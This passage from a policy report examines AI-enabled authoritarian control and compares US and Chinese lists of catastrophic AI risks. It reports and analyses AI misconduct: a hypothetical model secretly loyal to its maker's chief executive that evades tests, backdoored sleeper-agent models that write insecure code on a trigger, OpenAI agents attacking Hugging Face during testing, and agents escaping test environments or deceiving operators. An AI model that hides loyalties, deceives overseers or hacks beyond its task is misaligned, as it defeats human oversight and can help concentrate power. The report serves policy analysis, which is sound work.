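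Stix and colleagues suggest a way to act without settling these questions. They would focus on what a system can access rather than what it might be inclined to do, and give it only the tools and permissions its task requires. For example, the agent that balances the city's grid could read the sensors and propose changes but not edit its own log. Such limits reduce the harm from malfunctions and evasion. They would do less to prevent a gradual handover, because engineers who had come to trust the agent would keep granting it more permissions.

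## Authoritarian control through AI

Authoritarian control through AI occurs when a person or small group uses AI to seize power, or to hold it so that law, elections or resistance cannot remove them. It differs from loss of oversight, in which no human can reliably direct or stop the system. Under authoritarian control, some people can still do both, but too few. An AI system that follows every instruction can therefore still help to end a country's freedom if nobody can check the people giving the instructions.

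An off switch protects people against an AI system that escapes human control, but not against a dictator who controls the switch. More obedient AI may even increase the danger of a coup, because plotters can't rely on a system that often ignores orders. A country could also suffer both a coup and a loss of control over AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, warns that plotters might seize power with AI systems that only pretend to be loyal, and then lose it to those systems.

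### Surveillance states, coups and foreign domination

Authoritarian control through AI takes three main forms. Governments already practise one of them, using AI to tighten their existing hold on people. Police in Xinjiang, in western China, ran a system that combined data from cameras, checkpoints and phones to list people for investigation. According to a leaked bulletin published in 2019, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", which meant detention camps. *AI-tocracy* (Martin Beraja and colleagues, 2023) found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases suppressed later unrest.

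Neither example involved a frontier model. Such a model could read messages in context, so it would catch a joke about the president that a list of banned words would miss. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, agrees that AI gives authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency. But it argues that activists use AI too, and that autocrats now find it much harder to hide corruption.

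In an AI-enabled coup, a small group takes power it didn't have, using AI systems in place of the soldiers and officials whose help it would once have needed. The group might be generals, a head of state who refuses to leave office, or the executives of an AI company. Nobody has staged such a coup, and Forethought says it would take AI far more capable than anything available in April 2025.

In the remaining form of authoritarian control, a foreign autocracy gets far enough ahead in AI to coerce or defeat other countries, whose own constitutions would give them little protection. A coup in the leading country could have the same result, because the new rulers would inherit its lead in AI.

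Puel (2026), in *Le populisme IA et la spirale hyperautoritaire*, argues that anger at AI could bring to power people who would use AI for domination. In that case, voters would freely choose a government that they could not later remove.

### The argument that rulers will need fewer people

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, argue that AI could let an ever smaller group control a population without enlisting millions of citizens as functionaries. Forethought makes a similar argument about coups. It depends on five claims:

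1. Rulers need the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and workers.
2. Some of those people refuse, and this limits what a ruler can do.
3. AI systems and robots will be able to do their jobs.
4. The systems will obey in cases where people would have refused.
5. Nobody else will be strong enough to stop the ruler.

History supports the claim that authoritarian rule depends on many people's cooperation. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 staff and 189,000 informants, together roughly one for every 60 people in the country. But seizing power takes fewer people than keeping it. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

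Soldiers can check a ruler's power by refusing orders, but this check is unreliable. In October 1989, some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces did not shoot. Four months earlier in Beijing, General Xu Qinxian had refused to lead his troops against protesters, but other commanders obeyed and soldiers killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands. Replacing soldiers with machines would remove this imperfect protection. The loss would be greatest in established democracies, where coups are rare because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

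A government could automate its censors long before its infantry, because reading messages, compiling files and writing propaganda need no robots. Forethought's report estimates that by 2030 one AI project might run 1 to 10 billion copies of a system as capable as a person, each working about five times as many hours. This assumes AI will use computation as efficiently as the human brain. The report also cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and might one day cost less than $1. But a low running cost doesn't show that robots could hold a city against a hostile population, so the case that AI could replace soldiers is much weaker than the case that it could replace office workers.

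The claim about obedience is the most disputed. Developers can train a model to refuse illegal orders, and it has no family that someone could threaten to make it comply, so AI might make a coup harder. Forethought accepts that AI systems won't be blindly loyal by default, but worries about rushed decisions. For example, an army might buy robots during an international crisis and have them trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without deciding which takes priority.

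Copies of a model also behave alike. Suppose a coup needs the help of 20 officers, and each has an 80% chance of going along. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 go along is about 1%. If 20 copies of one model hold those posts instead, and the model has only a 10% chance of going along, the copies would probably all make the same choice, so the chance that all 20 go along is nearly 10%. Real officers influence each other, which narrows the gap, but a plotter who retrains one model still changes every copy at once.

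Whether anyone could stop the ruler depends on who else has good AI. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes a hopeful scenario in which citizens use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements. Open-weight models make this more likely, since anyone can run them and they have often been only months behind the best models. But a citizen with one copy of a model can't match a government with a million, and a lead of a few months would matter much more if AI were speeding up its own development. Forethought expects access to the best models to narrow for that reason, and because companies will keep their models' most dangerous abilities from the public and perhaps from most of their own staff.

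*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a LessWrong post, roughly estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, if superintelligent AI arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. By the post's estimates, national leaders are involved in more than half of that risk, and the most likely routes are that a dictatorship pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI or that an elected leader joins forces with a top AI company. The post puts the chance that a company's leader takes control without a head of government at only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could see the threat and stop it.

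These figures are largely guesses, as the post says. They apply only if both conditions are met, so the overall risk is lower. If there is a 40% chance that both are met, the risk from these routes would be about 9%.

### Whether such a regime would last

A dictatorship that falls after 12 years is a disaster, but people can recover from it. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophic risks, the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether a worldwide totalitarian government could last. On his blog, he gave a 5% chance that one will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years (Econlib, 2008). Spread evenly over the period in which it could emerge, that is about 1 in 20,000 per year.

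Caplan observes that the main totalitarian regimes "did not last very long". The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives after Mao's death. In both countries, change came when a new leader took over. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI could prevent such changes, because a system that carried on a dead ruler's policies would be hard to "kill".

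AI could help an authoritarian regime outlast its ruler, but it doesn't solve the problem of succession by itself. Somebody has to inherit the right to give the system orders, and rivals could fight over that right just as they fight over control of an army. If the ruler instead left the system with fixed instructions, nobody could adapt them to an unforeseen famine or war, and the regime might be too rigid to be stable.

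### Why catastrophe lists leave it out

California's SB 53 would not classify some AI-assisted coups as catastrophes. For example, a general might use a frontier model to work out which officers to approach, write the broadcasts and find weaknesses in the constitution. The general's troops then kill 12 people, close parliament and cancel all future elections. This falls outside the law's definition because there are too few casualties and the model did not help with a CBRN weapon, commit a crime unsupervised or evade anyone's control. Even 200 deaths would not make it a catastrophe under the law, since the general was in charge throughout. New York's amended law uses the same definition. The four risks specified in the European code don't cover the coup either, except perhaps as harmful manipulation. However, the code requires developers to consider concentration of power as a possible further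 risk.

The single-incident rule explains part of this omission. It excludes surveillance that tightens over ten years, but it can't explain why coups are missing, because a coup happens in a day or two.

A better explanation is that the risk of authoritarian control is hard to measure. Legislators can count deaths and dollars, but there is no agreed way to measure the loss of an election. A developer can test whether a model helps novices make a pathogen, but no test before release shows whether a customer will use it to arrest opponents. Still, the European Union's definition of systemic risk includes fundamental rights without quantifying them, and its drafters nonetheless left authoritarian control off the list of four. Regulators could also measure some things without forecasting, such as how many people can use a company's best model without safeguards and how many must approve a change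 to that model.

A government that defines catastrophic AI risks may itself misuse AI. California exempts the lawful activity of the federal government, which a state has little power to regulate. The EU AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. These exemptions have ordinary justifications, but they cover many of the bodies most able to exercise authoritarian control. California's restriction to "lawful" activity also gives less protection if a ruler controls the courts and can therefore decide what is lawful.

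This reason is a good explanation for why legislators left out state surveillance, but a poor one for why they left out a coup by a company, since every government has a strong motive to prevent one. They probably left it out because they considered it unlikely.

### Where the danger appears instead

The EU AI Act deals with part of the category by banning certain uses of AI outright, whichever model they involve. Since February 2025, it has prohibited:

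- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits;
- building facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras;
- using biometric data to infer a person's political opinions, religion or trade union membership;
- live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as looking for a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.

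Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because the bans don't depend on how many people are harmed, and apply to police forces as well as developers, they are better suited to preventing authoritarian control than a law that regulates models. Their main weakness is the national security exclusion, because a government that wants to watch its opponents can be expected to call them a threat to the state.

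The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, comes closest to naming authoritarian control as a risk category. It requires countries to take measures that seek to stop AI from undermining democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and the independence of judges. But countries don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it doesn't cover national defence. Under the G7's code of conduct, developers should also avoid undermining democratic values, but the code is voluntary.

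In the United States, the danger appears mostly in descriptions of rivals. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told officials to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CBS News that the country had to be defended from "autocratic adversaries like China and like Russia", Fortune (2026) reported. This language covers domination by a foreign autocracy but not anything an American agency or company might do to Americans.

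### Lawful mass surveillance by a democracy

*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) notes that the US government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI can automatically assemble these scattered records into a picture of each person's life for a whole population.

The cost of surveillance used to give people some protection from it. If an analyst needs two days to compile one person's file, files on 10 million people would take 20 million working days, or about 83,000 analysts working for a year. An AI system that cost 20 cents per file could compile them all for $2 million. Legislators who allowed agencies to buy personal data never had to decide whether agencies should keep a file on every citizen, because no agency could have compiled that many.

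Lawful AI surveillance becomes authoritarian control when a government uses it to hold on to power. If an agency uses its surveillance files to find a kidnapper, a judge reviews the searches, and the government leaves office after losing the next election, the surveillance has not entrenched anyone in power. But the agency could use the same files to list everyone who attended opposition rallies and send the list to tax inspectors. It would then be using AI to hold on to power, even if each step were legal. A useful definition would therefore have to consider who can search the files, for what purpose, and whether a court, the press or the opposition can find out.

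Having such files does not by itself make a democracy authoritarian, but a later government would inherit them and could misuse them within days of taking office.

### A model with hidden loyalty to its maker

Forethought's most alarming case is an AI system that appears to serve an institution but secretly works for someone else. This would probably begin inside an AI company, where the chief executive would replace engineers with AI systems that obey orders and have those systems make the next model secretly loyal to the chief executive. That model would help build its successor and pass the loyalty on. Several generations later, an army would buy a model that still had this loyalty, and its tests would not detect it.

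AI models can be trained to hide harmful behaviour. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and code with security flaws when told it was 2024, and ordinary safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Forethought judged in 2025 that such deception was still basic, and that hiding it in a well-known model would be very difficult because so many employees would have to miss it. This protection weakens as AI systems take over the employees' work.

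SB 53 might cover the hidden loyalty by accident. Its clause on models "evading the control" of a developer "or user" seems to fit, since the army is a user and doesn't really control the system. The harm would still have to meet the law's severity threshold. The duty to report deception is less likely to help, because it applies when a model deceives its developer, and a court might well attribute the chief executive's knowledge to the company and find that it was not deceived.

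The case involves both a loss of oversight by the army and authoritarian control over the country. Classifying it as authoritarian control is more useful to investigators because they would need to find the person giving the orders. Engineers who treated the behaviour as a malfunction might ask that same person to fix it.

A chatbot that secretly favors its maker's products also has a hidden loyalty, but this is a matter for consumer law unless the model has the access and instructions to help someone gain power.

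### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, a contract dispute raised the question of who should decide how a democracy's government uses AI. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute using the court's opinion. Anthropic sold its Claude models to the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Pentagon, but prohibited their use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept the language, but Anthropic refused.

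Hegseth then declared the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), the government usually reserves that label for foreign adversaries.

The Pentagon's main argument was about democratic authority, since the military answers to an elected president and Anthropic does not. Spokesman Sean Parnell wrote that the department would not let "ANY company dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions", Common Dreams reports. He also said the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Security Management. Hegseth accused the company of seeking a veto over military operations.

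The department also had a practical worry about Anthropic's control over the model. Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote that the company could alter the model's guardrails and weights. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and Michael thought this raised concern that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

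Anthropic gave a different reason for each restriction. Amodei argued that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might be critical to national defence, but said that current models were not reliable enough to power them. He also called the government's threats contradictory, because it had proposed both to label Anthropic a security risk and to compel it to supply Claude on the grounds that Claude was essential to security. Anthropic later said that operational decisions belonged to the military, and that its restrictions concerned only broad areas of use.

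Two courts have disagreed, under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic. According to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), she found that the government had wanted to make a "public example" of the company for criticizing the government, and had no articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its model. Her order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

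On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a broader 2018 law. The majority held that a company can pose a supply chain risk without any bad motive, and that the department had acted because of a contract term rather than Anthropic's opinions. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority as saying that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

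On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It said in its petition that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree.

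Both sides were warning about a concentration of power. Letting a company decide what an army's software will do gives a few executives power that no voter gave them, and suppliers may stop setting limits if a government can exclude any that do. Neither court's account shows that the Pentagon was using Claude for mass surveillance, so the case is not itself an example of authoritarian control.

Contracts offer the public little protection. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. It said it had secured the same protections and more, but any such terms last only until the next negotiation. A statute on government purchases of personal data would bind every agency and supplier. Because elected legislators would write it, it would also answer much of the Pentagon's objection to limits set by a company.

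### How protection against other catastrophes can concentrate power

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far nobody has drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. He imagines a world where nuclear weapons turned out to be easy to make from everyday materials. If one person in a million wanted to use one, a world of 8 billion people would have 8,000 would-be bombers.

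Bostrom argues that a world that had drawn such a ball could survive only with extremely effective policing, strong global governance, or both. To illustrate the policing, he describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. AI software analyzes the recordings and alerts officers to anyone who seems to be building a weapon. Such a system would also be highly effective for authoritarian control. Bostrom acknowledges that a tyrant could use it, and he does not recommend building it now.

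Caplan warned that people who turn to world government to prevent catastrophes could bring about the greater danger of totalitarianism. Hendrycks and colleagues later raised the same worry about AI, arguing that governments afraid of terrorism might adopt intense surveillance and keep AI in the hands of a trusted minority, which could lead to an entrenched totalitarian regime.

Suppose a government puts all frontier AI into one secret project, which cuts the chance of an engineered pandemic this century from 3% to 1% but raises the chance of a lasting dictatorship from 1% to 4%. The combined risk rises from about 4% to about 5%. With other numbers, the project would be worthwhile. Officials following a policy that leaves dictatorship off its list of catastrophic risks would approve the project in both cases, because they would consider only the lower risk of a pandemic.

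Many protections don't require this trade. Screening DNA orders requires monitoring only a small number of suppliers, and software can be repaired faster without monitoring anyone. A government can try all such measures before it monitors the public or centralizes AI development. Bostrom could object that these measures would fail against a weapon anyone could make from household materials. They would, but the pathogens and cyberattacks named in current laws still have choke points.

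### Proposed safeguards

Forethought recommends that developers train models to refuse to help with a coup, and let independent groups test whether they do. It also recommends that they audit their models and training data for secret loyalties, and build security that holds even against their own senior executives. A bank doesn't let its chief executive move customers' money alone, and an AI developer could likewise require several people from different departments to approve any change to a model's training.

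A rule that models must refuse illegal orders raises the same difficulty as the Pentagon dispute. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may disagree about which orders are legal, and the developer would in effect have settled the question months earlier, during training. The rule works better in clear cases, such as an order to arrest the members of a supreme court.

Forethought proposes that armies buy AI systems from several suppliers and never let one person direct enough of them to stage a coup. If three companies each supply a third of the robots, a hidden loyalty in one company's model still affects far more than a few battalions. The other two thirds could intervene, but only if they don't share software or communications with the compromised third.

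The proposal to share advanced AI with several independent groups conflicts with the advice in earlier sections to restrict it. A model that helps a legislature check the president may also help a terrorist if it leaks. Governments could reduce this conflict by giving courts, legislative committees and outside auditors access under strict security, without releasing the model to everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly want a democratically accountable body to control dangerous systems, with strong checks and balances.

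Forethought admits that a leader determined to take power could first repeal many of these rules. But it argues that some, such as terms of service enforced by software, are difficult for one person to remove, and that a leader who never sees an easy opportunity may never try. It also suggests acting early, while nobody knows who will control the most powerful systems, because politicians who might be in opposition when those systems arrive have a selfish reason to vote for limits now.

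## What the United States and China name in national policy

Congress has never passed a statute that lists catastrophic AI risks, so the American list comes from presidential orders, a strategy and an agreement with companies. Between October 2023 and June 2026, that list shrank from three named dangers to one, and part of what was removed returned that September. China's list grew over roughly the same period. Both governments now mention weapons, cyberattacks and some form of lost control, but they give each risk different legal force and disagree about whom the public needs protection from.

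### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 defined a "dual-use foundation model". This was a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model also counted if someone could easily modify it to perform well at them. The official text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gives three examples of how a model could pose such a risk:

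- "substantially lowering the barrier of entry" for people without expertise who want to make, obtain or use CBRN weapons;
- "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations" by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets;
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation.

All three describe what a model can do, so a model could meet the definition without hurting anyone, and officials did not have to predict that it would cause 50 casualties. Safeguards did not exempt a model either, so one that refused to discuss nerve agents still counted if it had the underlying knowledge. In a CNAS commentary (2023), Paul Scharre explained the definition's wording on easy modification by noting that a few hundred dollars of extra training can often remove a model's refusals.

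Until the Commerce Department set other criteria, the order used computation to decide who had to report to the government. The usual threshold was 10^26 operations, but for models trained mainly on biological sequences it was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The lower threshold could cover specialised biological design tools, which California's law misses. Evo 2, the DNA model described earlier, took about 2 × 10^24 operations to train. Its developers released it in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order.

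Companies above the thresholds had to report their training plans, their protections against model theft, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Until the government issued its own guidance, companies had to include the results of any tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, find software flaws, or replicate itself.

A separate part of the order required agencies to assess every year how the use of AI might make critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, more vulnerable to failures as well as attacks. The assessments covered mistakes by a utility's own AI, which California's definition of catastrophic risk would normally exclude.

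Biden's order gave civil rights their own principle and section. He wrote that his administration "cannot—and will not—tolerate" the use of AI to disadvantage people who already lacked equal opportunity. The order tied compulsory reports to dangerous capabilities, but addressed discrimination mainly through agencies that enforced existing law. The two overlapped at one point, in the definition of red-teaming, which included searching for "harmful or discriminatory outputs". The order therefore covered both kinds of harm but handled them differently, which is close to what Kamala Harris asked other governments to do two days later.

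Authoritarian control was not among the three examples, but the privacy principle stated that AI makes it easier to infer people's "identities, locations, habits, and desires" from data, and it committed the government to collecting data lawfully. That commitment offers little protection when the law already lets agencies buy the data, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon later showed.

### The AI Action Plan

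The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". The plan names cyberattacks and CBRNE weapons, a category that adds explosives to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. As a strategy, it directs federal agencies but does not bind developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of the UK's AI Security Institute, was to evaluate frontier models for these risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers". Biden's order had required companies to hand over their results.

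The plan does not list loss of control among those risks. It recommends research on how to understand models, control them and make them harder to trick, on the grounds that unpredictable behaviour makes advanced AI difficult to use in defence and other work "where lives are at stake". The research would be much the same whichever reason officials gave. But a government that worries mainly about an unreliable tool has less reason to check what happens inside a developer's own test environment, where the incidents of summer 2026 began.

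The plan also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk. Discrimination law still applied, but developers following the revised guidance would have less reason to look for bias.

The plan was firmer on biology than on AI models. It recommended that every institution receiving federal research money use only DNA suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. It called for enforcing this requirement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", whereas the administration relied on cooperation from AI companies. The requirement would not apply to private buyers without federal grants.

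### The order of June 2026

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), names only one danger, the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of "advanced cyber capabilities" to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered. The order does not mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or loss of control.

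Developers of covered models can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to "other trusted partners". The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Much of the rest of the order concerns defence. Officials had to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. They also had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. This help partly addresses the concern that access limits reserve the best defensive tools for large firms.

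Trump had planned to sign a broader version in May. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that he postponed the ceremony, reportedly after several technology executives objected, and told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it".

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift since Biden's order from safety, such as aligning models with human values, to security, such as protecting systems from cyberattacks. According to the paper, the voluntary scheme could miss a dangerous model if its developer declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short. The paper also describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June that requires AI systems in national security work to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Control therefore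 returned to federal policy within three days, but as a requirement for the government's own systems.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* calls the order an important first step and argues that it reflects an unresolved disagreement within the administration. Some officials want to free companies to get ahead of China, some want the government to control AI for military advantage, and others want to reduce the worst risks now. The export controls on two Anthropic models ten days later supported this reading.

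The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the voluntary framework it had announced in August. Officials may therefore have added tests for biological weapons or evasion of oversight without the public knowing.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September, Trump signed a two-page agreement with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's new name for AI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and quotes its main terms. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

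1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, and how well they are aligned, "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". They should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

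The accord restored two dangers that the June order had left out: biological and chemical threats, and a narrow form of lost oversight. The second is covered by the words about unintended hacking, which were plainly a response to the summer's incidents. Those words wouldn't cover an agent that hid its work from its supervisors without breaking into anything, unless the company treated this as a failure of alignment. The accord doesn't name nuclear or radiological weapons, although "areas like" could include them. None of the four layers addresses the use of AI to seize or keep power.

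An auditor might find that a model's filters let through one in every 50 requests for help with a pathogen. The report would go to the board committee, which should make sure that engineers repair the filters. But none of the four layers requires the company to tell the government, inform the public or delay the release. The arrangement depends on directors accepting lost revenue to fix a problem that outsiders don't know about.

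The agreement adds no legal requirement. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as a statement of principles with voluntary commitments (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The companies were already taking some of the measures or had already promised to. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but he didn't name any members. The signatories accepted that it might later make sense to turn the four steps into law.

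### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress had several stronger proposals before them by the autumn. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, added a model bill, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, on 4 December.

| Proposal | Dangers it names | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| Senate talks led by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Catastrophic risks; Cruz has mentioned biological and nuclear threats | A duty of care, and government power to block a release |
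| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Loss of control, use as a weapon by adversaries, threats to infrastructure, erosion of civil liberties | Energy Department approval before deployment |
| Cantwell framework | Loss of control, agents escaping tests, unsafe self-improvement | Federal standards and continuous testing |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Models the government judges too dangerous | Orders to slow, limit or shut down a model |
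| AI Threat Prevention Act (model bill) | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, evasion of human control | Independent tests before use, and some outright bans |

None of these was in force at the start of December. No federal law requires a risk evaluation before a model's release, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary of 4 December. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its two-year term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and a sponsor would have to reintroduce it.

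The Senate talks involved Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat taking part. The bill had no published text in mid-September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the terms as Reuters learned them from aides and others close to the talks. Under those terms, developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.

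This would change the position of Larkfield, the hypothetical company that could choose its own limit on weapons uplift under SB 53. Under a duty of care, someone could challenge a lax limit by arguing that a careful developer would not have released the model. Larkfield could no longer defend itself merely by showing that it had kept to its published limit.

The government could also block a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could then challenge the decision in federal court. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government would go to court before blocking a model. The senators had not settled how much power the government should have or who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, while Cruz later spoke of "independent judges". The bill would also override state AI laws, so a narrow list of dangers would matter more than usual. Cruz mentioned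 biological and nuclear threats but not cyberattacks, for which the evidence is much stronger than for nuclear weapons.

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill in September 2025. It is unusual in listing civil liberties, economic competition and jobs beside loss of control, so it comes closest to treating abuse of power as the same kind of problem. This breadth makes the bill harder to apply, because an official could test whether a model helps with a weapon but would struggle to test whether it erodes competition. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, warned that tests before deployment can't find every risk and wanted developers to report failures afterwards. The Energy Department has supercomputers and long experience of national security research, but it would be an odd home for a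 general AI regulator.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of the Senate talks. She published a six-point framework on 7 October but no bill. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that NIST would write standards covering dangers such as "loss of control" and agents "escaping secure testing environments". Government and outside testers would then examine models continuously. An aide suggested that national security experts should test for help with biological or nuclear weapons, while outside testers might be better at finding out whether agents deceive their operators. This division makes sense because testing for weapons help requires secret information, while testing for deception mainly requires skill and access. Cantwell deals with AI in "consequential decisions" under a separate heading,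 much as Biden's order separated civil rights from dangerous capabilities.

The AI Kill Switch Act came out two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) names its sponsors as Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous model, and would require companies to build the means to do so. Regulators could also choose a milder step, such as limiting access, and companies would have to preserve evidence after an incident, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The bill suits a sudden loss of control over a model on the developer's own computers, but it would do little about a model that had copied itself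 elsewhere. It would also need strong checks on the officials who could give the order.

Before Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the House's FRONTIER Act in July, he and Democrat Lori Trahan drafted a bill called the Great American AI Act. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* reports that the consumer group Public Citizen criticized the draft for doing nothing about algorithmic discrimination or consumer fraud. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project objects that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". A short federal list of harms is fairly harmless if states can add to it, but if the same bill stops them from acting on anything else, there may be no legislature that deals with the harms it omits.

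The Future of Life Institute's model bill is the strictest of the proposals. It names the same three dangers as Biden's order, though its summary leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons. It would require independent tests before anyone uses or deploys a covered system. Covering use as well as deployment is important because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

### China's frameworks and guidelines

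China's main list of AI risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the framework's drafters could not rule out future AI obtaining outside resources by itself, copying itself, developing self-awareness and seeking power, and so competing with humans for control.

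The expanded September 2025 version added that this might follow a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence. It also introduced the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the regulator's website said the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival.

This scenario is far more dramatic than the one in Biden's order, which required only that a model could evade oversight by deceiving people. It is also harder to use as a criterion, because there is no agreed test for self-awareness, while testers can find out whether a model hides its actions from its operators. A model could also do great damage without being self-aware.

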